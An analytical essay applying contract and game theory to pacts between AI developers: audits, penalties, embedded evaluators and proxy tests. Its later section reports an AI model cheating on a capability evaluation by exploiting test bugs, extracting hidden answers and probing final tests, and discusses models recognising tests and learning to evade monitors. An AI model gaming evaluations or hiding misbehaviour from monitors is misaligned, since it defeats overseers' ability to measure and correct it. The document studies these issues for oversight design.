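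Better designs exist. Fehr and colleagues used their findings on retaliation to develop a game with high rates of truth-telling. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) designed a two-stage game in which the parties report simultaneously, and proved that it still works when they have small doubts about the state of the world. In their experiments, it produced more truth-telling than several rival designs, and participants were willing to use it when given the choice. Simultaneous reports probably help because neither party can revise its beliefs after hearing the other's report, which is how the seller went wrong in the example with signals.

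### A version for two developers

None of these papers is about AI developers, so the following version is an inference with invented numbers. In it, two developers have agreed to a cap on training runs, and each must regularly report to a neutral body whether it is conducting a run above the cap.

1. If a developer admits to such a run, it pays a charge of 6.
2. If it denies having one, its rival may accept the denial or challenge it.
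3. After a challenge, the developer pays 5 into a fund. It must then either shut its largest data centre for 30 days or pay a further 7.
4. If it pays the 7, the rival receives the 5 from the fund. If it shuts the data centre, the rival must pay 5 into the fund.

Suppose a shutdown costs a compliant developer 3, because it can move most of its customers' work to other sites, while a developer in breach, in the middle of a giant run, would lose 12. The compliant developer shuts the site because 3 is less than the payment of 7, and the one in breach pays because 7 is less than 12. The neutral body only has to confirm that the data centre is off, which it can do from power use and cooling equipment without knowing what the chips were doing.

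A developer in breach loses 6 if it confesses and 12 if it lies and its rival challenges. It will confess if it thinks a challenge is more likely than not. In the game from the first section, racing while the rival holds back gains 4, so a developer that expects to lose at least 6 will not start the run.

Rivalry complicates the challenger's incentives, because a developer may gain a good deal when its competitor's data centre stands idle, whereas the seller in the earlier example gains nothing from the buyer's misfortune. If the shutdown is worth 2 to the rival, its net loss from a false challenge falls from 5 to 3. If the shutdown were worth more than 5, the rival would challenge every denial, honest or not.

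The game also works only if the rival knows the facts, but rivals can see little of each other's training. With these numbers, a rival gains on average from a challenge whenever it thinks a breach is more than 37.5 per cent likely. Many innocent developers could then face challenges, each of which costs them 8. Raising the fine for a failed challenge from 5 to 20 would lift the threshold to about 78 per cent. But rivals are seldom that sure, so they would rarely challenge, and a developer that thinks a challenge unlikely will lie.

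Retaliation is less of a danger here. A developer caught in breach could shut its data centre out of spite, but this would cost it at least 50 cents for each dollar its rival lost. Renegotiation remains a threat, since the two developers could agree to drop a challenge and keep the money they would have paid in fines. They could make this harder by paying deposits into the fund beforehand and giving the fund a right to the money that they cannot cancel by themselves.

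### Breaches that are over

The game for developers works only because a run in progress changes what the developer wants now. If the run had already finished, a shutdown would harm a guilty developer no more than an innocent one, and both would make the same choice.

This limit applies to message games in general. If every party ranks all the outcomes the same way in two states, reports that are an equilibrium in one are also an equilibrium in the other. Adding stages does not help, because the parties would make the added choices the same way in both states. Maskin and Tirole therefore restrict their theorem to contracts that give the parties the same utilities in any two states that differ only in ways that don't affect their preferences. They point out that the standard contract between an employer and a worker is an exception. Last year's profit does not change how a risk-neutral employer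 ranks sums of money today, but a good contract can still pay the worker more if the profit was high, because a court can verify the profit.

The table applies this test to four breaches of a possible pact, assuming that the rival knows of each.

| Breach | What the guilty developer would now avoid | Could a message game expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A run above the cap, still in progress | A shutdown | Yes |
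| A run above the cap that ended last year | Nothing, if its rivals have since caught up | No |
| Skipped safety tests on a model awaiting release | A supervised test, if it fears the result | Sometimes |
| Forbidden use of a new model during a 14-day wait that has ended | Nothing | No |

Skipped tests are an intermediate case. A developer that has seen its model pass will accept a supervised test more readily than one that doesn't know what the test will find. But a developer that skipped the tests and is confident its model would pass will accept just as readily, so the game will not expose it.

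Developers should therefore ask for reports while a breach would still affect what the guilty party wants. Monthly questions about runs in progress can reveal more than an inquiry at the end of the year.

Dislike of lying could make this limit less strict. An executive who would hate to sign a false statement has different preferences after a breach than before it, even if no money depends on the statement. The behavior of the Melbourne students suggests that such feelings matter. A pact could require named executives to sign the reports, though a company might choose signers who know little or don't mind lying.

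### Three or more observers

If three developers all know whether one of them broke the cap, the adjudicator can ask all three, follow the majority and fine anyone who disagrees with the other two. If two of them tell the truth, the third cannot change the verdict by lying and would be fined for trying. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the scheme needs no challenges. This holds even for a breach that ended long ago, because the fine depends only on whether a developer's report matches the other two.

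Lies that the developers agree on are an equilibrium for the same reason. If all three developers broke the cap, each gains when they all deny it, and none can profit by confessing alone. Two developers could also falsely accuse the third. Denying the accusation would only bring the third an additional fine for disagreeing.

Developers that deal with each other for years have more opportunity to agree on lies. *Repeated Nash Implementation* examines what happens when the parties play such games repeatedly. If they can foresee the end, the prospect of later collusion can give one of them a reason to abandon an agreed lie early, which makes truthful outcomes easier to secure than in a single game. If there is no end and the parties are patient, the gains from future collusion outweigh that reason, and only outcomes that are efficient for the parties themselves can last. Developers that all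 benefit from restraint could still keep a pact in that case, but they would have no reason to report breaches that harm only the public.

An independent assessor among the observers would have less reason to join in a lie, but under majority rule the developers could still outvote the assessor. The pact would therefore have to treat a single dissenting report as grounds for inspecting the records, and could not fine the dissenter just for disagreeing with the others.

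## How much checking is enough when checking is costly?

Inspecting a developer's records takes skilled people and may expose trade secrets, so the parties to a pact have to decide how often it is worth doing. Economists call this kind of problem *costly state verification*, in which one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. Here, an *audit* is a check on what a developer has reported. The theory comes from lending, insurance and taxation, and applying it to AI developers is an inference.

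### Why random checks are cheaper

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project and alone sees what it earns. The repayment has to be the same for every report the lender doesn't check, because otherwise the entrepreneur would report whichever unchecked result cost him least. The lender therefore needs to check only when the entrepreneur claims he cannot pay that amount.

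*Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) showed that the best contract of this kind is an ordinary loan. The borrower either repays a fixed sum or goes bankrupt, in which case the lender pays for an inspection and takes whatever is left. Because the lender takes everything in bad years, it can accept a lower fixed repayment, which makes bankruptcies and inspections rarer.

In both models, the lender either always or never checks a given report. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) and *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) allow random checks and find that these are generally cheaper.

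Suppose a project earns 2 or 10 with equal probability, an inspection costs the lender 1, and the lender has to recover 3.75 on average after paying for inspections. If it inspects every report of 2, it must charge 6.5 when the project earns 10. If it inspects half of those reports and takes everything from a borrower it catches lying, it can charge only 6. A borrower who has earned 10 then keeps 4 by telling the truth. If he lies and reports 2, he keeps 8 if he isn't inspected and nothing if he is. That also averages 4, so he gains nothing by lying.

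A lender needs to check a borrower's claims of failure, which he makes only in bad years, whereas the claims that need checking in a pact are claims of compliance, which every developer will make in every period. Checking them all would mean auditing every developer all the time, so choosing which reports to check at random is even more useful for a pact than for a loan.

Some terms do lead developers to make claims like that of a borrower who says he can't repay. Under a 14-day wait like Anthropic's, which exempts safety work, an auditor could ignore the days when nobody used the new model and concentrate on the jobs that the developer labelled as safety work.

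### How often to audit a developer

In the game from the first section, a developer gains 4 by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose an auditor checks the developer in any period with probability *a*, detects a breach with probability *d* if there is one, and never accuses a complier. The adjudicator's *p* is then *a* times *d*, its *q* is zero, and the earlier condition becomes

*a* · *d* · *F* ≥ 4.

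If *d* is 0.5 and the penalty *F* is 40, the auditor has to check one period in five. If the developer can pay at most 8, the auditor has to check every period. If the developer can pay less than 8, no audit rate is enough, because even auditing every period misses half of all breaches.

| Chance that an audit detects a breach (*d*) | Penalty of 8 | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 40 | Penalty of 80 |
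|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never enough | Never enough | Every period | 50% of periods |
| 0.5 | Every period | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 22% | 11% | 6% |

Large penalties reduce the need for audits. If each audit lowers the developer's payoff by 2 through staff time and leaked secrets, a developer that complies has an expected payoff of 9.6 when the penalty is 40, but only 8 when the penalty is 8. Both are well above the 5 it would get without a pact.

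The developer must not know in advance which periods the auditor will choose. An auditor who came every fifth period would deter breaches only in the audited periods, unless the auditor could reliably check the other four from records.

Auditing mistakes have a limited effect on the calculation. Suppose the auditor wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the compliers it checks, with *d* still at 0.5. A complier then loses about 0.44 on average to false findings, whether the pact combines frequent audits with small penalties or rare audits with large ones. But under rare audits the whole loss falls on the few compliers who are wrongly accused, and a developer might reasonably refuse to sign a pact that could ruin it by mistake.

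Rewards can help when the penalty is too small. Both papers on random audits recommend rewarding people whom an audit shows to have been honest. If a developer receives *B* after a clean audit, a complier collects it more often than a developer in breach, and the condition becomes *a* · *d* · (*F* + *B*) ≥ 4. The pact then holds with a penalty of only 4, a reward of 4 and an audit every period. The developers could fund the rewards by each paying in 4 at the start of every period, so a complier would get its own money back.

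### An auditor with nothing to find

The random-audit models assume that the auditor can commit to an audit rate. If every developer complies because it fears audits, the audits find nothing, and an auditor that pays for them but has made no commitment will be tempted to stop. Once developers notice that the audits have stopped, they have a reason to race.

Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1, catching a breach is worth 10 to it, and *d* is 0.5. The auditor then breaks even when developers breach in 20 per cent of periods. It stops auditing if they breach less often and audits constantly if they breach more often. If the gain from racing stays at 4 and the penalty at 40, then in equilibrium the auditor audits in one period in five and developers breach in one period in five.

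Doubling the penalty would let the auditor halve its audits, but developers would breach just as often, because the breach rate depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. Doubling the auditor's gain from catching a breach would halve the breach rate, but it would also give the auditor a reason to fabricate breaches.

A public lottery is a safer remedy. If the pact requires an audit of each developer the lottery picks, and pays the auditor for completing it, the auditor has a reason to do the audit even when they expect to find nothing. Somebody still has to confirm that the audits are thorough, for example by repeating a few of them.

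### Auditors who depend on the audited

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

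In the experiment, about half the plants kept the old system. At the others, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technicians repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

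If every plant that the old auditors reported was a real offender, they exposed about one offender in eight, so *d* in the audit formula would be 0.12. A pact with a penalty of 40 would then need audits in about 84 per cent of periods instead of 20 per cent, and a pact with a penalty of 20 would fail at any audit rate. The experiment changed several rules together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new method of payment. Its technicians could also repeat a measurement with the same instruments, which is harder to do with a judgement about an AI model.

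Some AI evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. The non-profit METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It has also openly criticised a developer, concluding in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion.

But an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be given access again. The random assignment of auditors in Gujarat removed this pressure. A pact could have a neutral body pick evaluators at random from an approved list.

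The list might be short, however. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would leave fewer evaluators available and prevent the same people from comparing two rivals under one standard.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangements for embedded evaluators on 15 October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess.

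Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

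SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is in the third tier, and six of its employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

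Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR also keeps the team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

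METR's November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models was separate from the embedded programme. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of Anthropic's founders says the study began well before the programme and accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study. The embedded team should be able to publish more, provided Anthropic keeps to its narrow categories for redaction.

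The study still illustrates what an insider can catch. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

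The difference matters most near a limit. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in comments published by Global Security Mag that evaluators who get an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and will leave some of them unread. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that bank examiners work on site in whole teams and draw on decades of established practice.

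Past assessments support his point about volume. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack was smaller. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

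A small team can still deter breaches if it picks projects at random. Suppose six evaluators can examine a tenth of a developer's projects in each period and detect half of the breaches in those projects. With random selection, *d* is 0.05 and a penalty of 80 is enough. If the developer knows which projects they will examine, it can put the breach in a project they won't examine, and *d* falls to zero. The developer can hide a breach in the same way if it can decide which records are off limits.

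Six people may also be more than enough to check some terms. With complete job logs, they could hardly miss a giant training run, but they might overlook forbidden internal use of a model, which could be a few jobs among thousands.

### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outsiders access like an employee's. By late November, OpenAI had not done so. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's first assessors, and their terms are considerably more restrictive than Altman promised.

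Transluce, a non-profit research group, will start a six-week pilot in early December. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. METR will study a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

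According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

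Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This objection is especially relevant to a pact, because an assessor can learn a great deal about a model's behaviour without learning whether the developer kept a promise.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

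| Level | Typical audit | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to a model and a few documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, sample logs and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of tests | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
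| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and all relevant decisions | Most concealment, including major hidden runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with secure hardware records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

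Transluce's pilot is close to the first level in length and in its reliance on what OpenAI chooses to provide, although the transcripts and safety documents resemble the second. METR's embedded team at Anthropic appears to be at or slightly above the second level. The team has broad access, but the third level requires full access to every model, the right to examine any system, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

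The level of auditing limits what a pact could contain. At the second level, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its release procedure. A cap on training runs needs the third level, because an auditor at the second may miss an undisclosed run. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The estimated fees are tiny for companies of this size, so the main obstacles are the risk to trade secrets and the shortage of people able to do the work. The scale also provides no values for *d*. An audit might catch half of all careless breaches but hardly any deliberate ones, and a pact needs a penalty that deters a developer trying to hide a breach.

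### Which findings could others rely on?

A clean report is weak evidence of compliance unless the audit was thorough. If a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has broken the pact, a clean audit with *d* at 0.5 lowers this to 11 per cent. With *d* at the 0.12 implied by the old system in Gujarat, it falls only to 18 per cent.

A finding of breach is more informative if the auditor rarely accuses parties that complied, but it has to reach the people who would act on it. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it found a problem in such a model, OpenAI's rivals would not learn of it. A pact on the pace of development would mainly concern unreleased models, so its auditor would have to be free to give the other parties at least a verdict.

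The verdict must also answer a clear question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A finding that a developer ran eight of ten required tests would therefore be more useful to an adjudicator than a finding that its models were "low risk", which another competent auditor might dispute.

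Refused access is easier to prove than most breaches. Transluce has said it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If a pact gave the auditor a right to certain records, the request and the refusal would prove a breach of that right, even if nobody learned what the records contained. The penalty for refusing would have to be at least as large as the penalty for the breach that the records might reveal, or a guilty developer would refuse. An innocent developer might also accept the penalty to protect a valuable secret, so the pact should let the auditor read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and take away only the answer to an agreed question.

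## Should a pact reward only the safety measures that can be checked?

An auditor can establish that a developer ran eight of ten required tests, but it is much harder to establish how well its engineers looked for dangers that no test covers. Attaching penalties only to the tests and leaving the rest to the developer can make the overall result worse, because people who gain from doing one task well may neglect another.

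Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model of this problem. One of their examples is a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder. Critics would rather pay a fixed wage, because they expect teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

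In the model, an employer can measure an agent's work on one task but not on another. The agent will do some of both without a reward. If the employer pays a reward *α* for each unit of measured work, and the measure contains no random error, the best reward is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. *C*₁₂ is how much an extra unit of work on one task raises the agent's cost of doing a little more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how much an extra unit of unmeasured work raises the cost of doing a little more of it. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each additional unit of measured work.

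Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 3 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 4. If the agent drops half a unit of unmeasured work for each additional measured unit, the best reward per measured unit is 1, and if it drops three-quarters of a unit, the best reward is zero. If measured work instead leads the agent to do more unmeasured work, as when good testing makes other safety research easier, the reward should exceed 3. Random error in the measure also lowers the best reward, because a cautious agent wants compensation for pay that depends on luck.

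Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best reward for the measured task is always zero. It arises when the unmeasured task is essential and the agent can shift attention freely between the two. They use it to explain why contracts for remodelling a house rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and such clauses are easy to write. A builder in a hurry might do careless work, and the homeowner can't measure its quality. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often include such clauses. Another explanation they find plausible is that homeowners keep changing the plans, which would cancel any deadline.

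### A developer with ten engineers

In a pact, avoiding a penalty works like a reward. To see how the size of the reward matters, suppose a developer has ten engineers and assigns three to safety work that an auditor can measure, three to safety work that nobody can measure, and four to other projects. The value of its safety work is the square root of measurable times unmeasurable work, so neither kind is worth anything without the other.

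The developer has its own reasons to work on safety, such as fear of accidents. Each of the six safety engineers is worth 2 to it, but adding more of either kind would not benefit it further. Of the four engineers on other projects, two are worth 0.5 each and two are worth 3 each.

| Reward for each engineer on measured work | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Other projects | Value of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
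| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward of 1 draws into measured work the two engineers who were doing the least valuable work. A reward of 4 draws in everyone, including the three who were looking for dangers that the tests miss. An adjudicator who saw only the measured work would conclude that the pact had more than tripled the developer's safety effort.

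In the earlier games, where a developer could only hold back or race, large penalties were better when breaches were hard to detect. When the developer also chooses between kinds of safety work, a larger penalty can do harm even if the adjudicator never makes a mistake.

### Do people really neglect what nobody measures?

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in south-eastern China that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the units, and did not record who had made them. In one round, the workers earned a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. In another, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. For the experiment, inspectors secretly checked every unit.

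The bonus raised output by 16 per cent compared with the letter, and raised the defect rate by an estimated 72 per cent. The raw average defect rate rose by less, from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of possible defects, and that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Workers on an hourly wage responded most: their output rose by 29 per cent and their defect rate by 97 per cent. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues report that the loss of quality was statistically significant only for these workers. Those already on piece rates may have been working near their limit before the bonus.

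Defects were so rare that the number of good units still rose. Roughly, if each unit has one chance of a defect, the raw averages imply 1.2 defects in 100 units made without the bonus and about 1.86 in the 116.2 units made with it. The bonus adds 16.2 units and 0.66 defects. Before counting the cost of the bonus, the factory benefits unless a defect costs more than about 25 good units are worth. A badly packed clock costs far less than that, but a serious flaw in a frontier model could cost far more.

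Many other studies found little or no distortion. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks whose quality managers could see. When an economics journal paid referees to report on time, they reported much faster, and their recommendations to the editor were as good as before. Only their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013) found that data-entry workers produced more when their employer switched from hourly pay to piece rates, and that enough monitoring could also improve quality.

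The neglect therefore seems worst when people expect nobody to look. This is encouraging for a pact with embedded evaluators, who could look at the unmeasured safety work even if no penalty depended on it. Hong and colleagues similarly recommend that employers who can't reward every part of a job at least observe the unrewarded parts and perhaps publish what they find.

### Minimum levels and bans

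A pact can also set a minimum and give no reward for exceeding it. Suppose the developer with ten engineers must put at least five on measured work or pay a penalty of 50. It moves the two engineers on the least valuable projects to measured work, which again leaves five on measured and three on unmeasured work. A penalty of 500 would have the same effect, because a sixth engineer on measured work would earn the developer nothing. The pact can therefore use the large penalties needed when detection is weak.

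But the minimum has to be set at the right level. If it were eight, the developer would also move all three engineers from unmeasured safety work, because it values their work less than that of the two on its best projects. Safety would again be worth nothing. The right level depends on how much the developer values its other projects, which its rivals don't know.

Employers can also encourage work that nobody can measure by restricting what else employees may do during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of offices that ban personal phone calls, since a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of working time. They predict more such restrictions where performance is harder to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during the day than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work.

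In the example, a pact could ban the two least valuable projects and call for the developer to divide the engineers between the two kinds of safety work. If neither kind is rewarded, the developer has no reason to refuse. It puts four engineers on each, and safety is worth 4, slightly more than the 3.9 from a weak reward. The developer loses 1 in both cases. In practice, the developer might invent a project that the pact doesn't list, so a ban has to cover close substitutes too.

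In the model, an employer may be right to forbid a valuable activity and permit a less valuable one if agents are more likely to spend too much time on the first. For AI developers, using AI to speed up their own research might be an example of the first kind. Even if that research is extremely valuable, a pact might have to restrict it because each developer would otherwise do too much of it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first person can't draw effort away from the second person's work. Dividing the tasks between teams within a developer would not achieve this, since the same executives set both budgets. A pact could instead require each developer to pay a fixed sum to an outside institute for safety research that is hard to measure. An adjudicator could easily check the payments,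 and no developer could move the institute's staff to work that is easier to measure.

### Scores that rise when safety doesn't

A proxy measure can fail even if it contains no random error. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a model by the economist George Baker in which the agent's actions affect the measure differently from the employer's real goal. The agent then puts effort into the wrong actions, and the best reward is weaker than standard theory suggests. Repeating a test can average out random error, but it can't correct this mismatch.

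In the following invented example, a developer can do three kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Adds to safety, per unit | Adds to the test score, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing unknown failures | 4 | 1 |
| Improving safeguards that the test covers | 2 | 2 |
| Coaching the model on the test | 0 | 4 |

Suppose *x* units of any one kind cost *x*²/2, so that each additional unit costs more than the last. If the developer receives a reward *b* for each point on the test, it does *b* units of the first kind, 2*b* of the second and 4*b* of the third. The total gain in safety is 8*b*, and the cost is 10.5*b*². The net gain is greatest, at about 1.5, when *b* is about 0.38. If an adjudicator could reward safety itself, the net gain would be 10. With a reward of 1 per point, the cost exceeds the gain in safety by 2.5.

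Before the pact, developers with high scores on a test may also have had safe models, because nobody had a reason to coach a model on that test. This record doesn't show that the test will still work once the pact rewards high scores. That depends on whether the actions a developer would take to raise its score also make its models safer. A limit on perplexity would need the same check.

### When the model games the test

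AI models can also create a mismatch themselves. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

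The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would be. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

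| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a pact limited models to a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply with the limit under the usual rule and exceed it under the other two. Even if the pact specified the usual rule, the limit would fall within the interval of 5 to 40 hours, so an adjudicator's *p* and *q* would be close together.

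The usual rule makes sense for estimating what a model can do honestly, but it also creates a perverse incentive. Every detected attempt to cheat lowers the score, so a developer that wanted to stay under a cap would benefit from a model that cheats. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, which would give the developer another way to affect the result and another reason to dispute it.

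Safety tests have a similar problem when models recognise them. OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent. A developer can halve that figure by halving the true rate, but the figure also halves if the model learns to recognise three-quarters of the tests while behaving the same towards real users. This could happen without any intention to deceive, if the developer keeps the training methods that produce the best scores.

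For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. METR argues that if OpenAI can detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. METR would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehavior.

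A pact that penalised developers for every incident their monitors found would therefore be dangerous. A better pact would require the practices that METR credits with exposing the problems. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model extensively, shared incidents with METR, and did not train the model to change what it writes in its chain of thought. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. An assessor could check the first two practices from monitoring records and the third from training records. Developers would then be penalised for ceasing to look for incidents rather than for finding them.

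Choosing the test at random could also help. Suppose real safety work costs a developer 8, and coaching a model to pass one known test costs 1. If the adjudicator draws the test from a secret pool of 20, and the developer has to prepare its model for each one separately, coaching costs 20 and real safety work is cheaper. This wouldn't work if the model could tell when it was being tested, because it would then behave well on all 20. The developers would also have to agree in advance on who writes the tests and what counts as a pass. Otherwise, a developer that failed could claim its test was unusually hard.

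### Leaving out terms that could be enforced

So far, the reason for omitting a checkable term has been that including it distorts effort. Rasmusen distinguishes this from a second reason, keeping something in reserve as a threat. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when some conduct can't be verified, it is often best to leave other, verifiable conduct unspecified too. The parties can then respond to what they observe but can't prove.

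Suppose two developers have promised each other to do careful safety work, which reduces each one's payoff by 2. An embedded evaluator tells each how careful the other has been, but neither could prove it to an adjudicator. Later they can pool their reports of security flaws. Pooling adds 3 to each one's payoff if both take part, but a developer that shares its reports when the other doesn't loses 1.

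If the pact makes pooling compulsory, a careless developer saves 2 and still receives the 3 from pooling. If pooling is voluntary, the careless developer's rival can refuse to take part, so the careless developer saves 2 but loses 3. Leaving the duty to pool out of the pact therefore gives both developers a reason to be careful, even though an adjudicator could easily have enforced that duty.

This argument has several weak points when applied to AI developers. The rival also loses 3 by refusing, so the two may renegotiate and pool their reports after all. Refusal could also harm the public if a flaw goes unfixed because one developer did not hear of it. And a developer can respond only to carelessness that it observes, so without the evaluator's report, making a duty voluntary would only weaken it.

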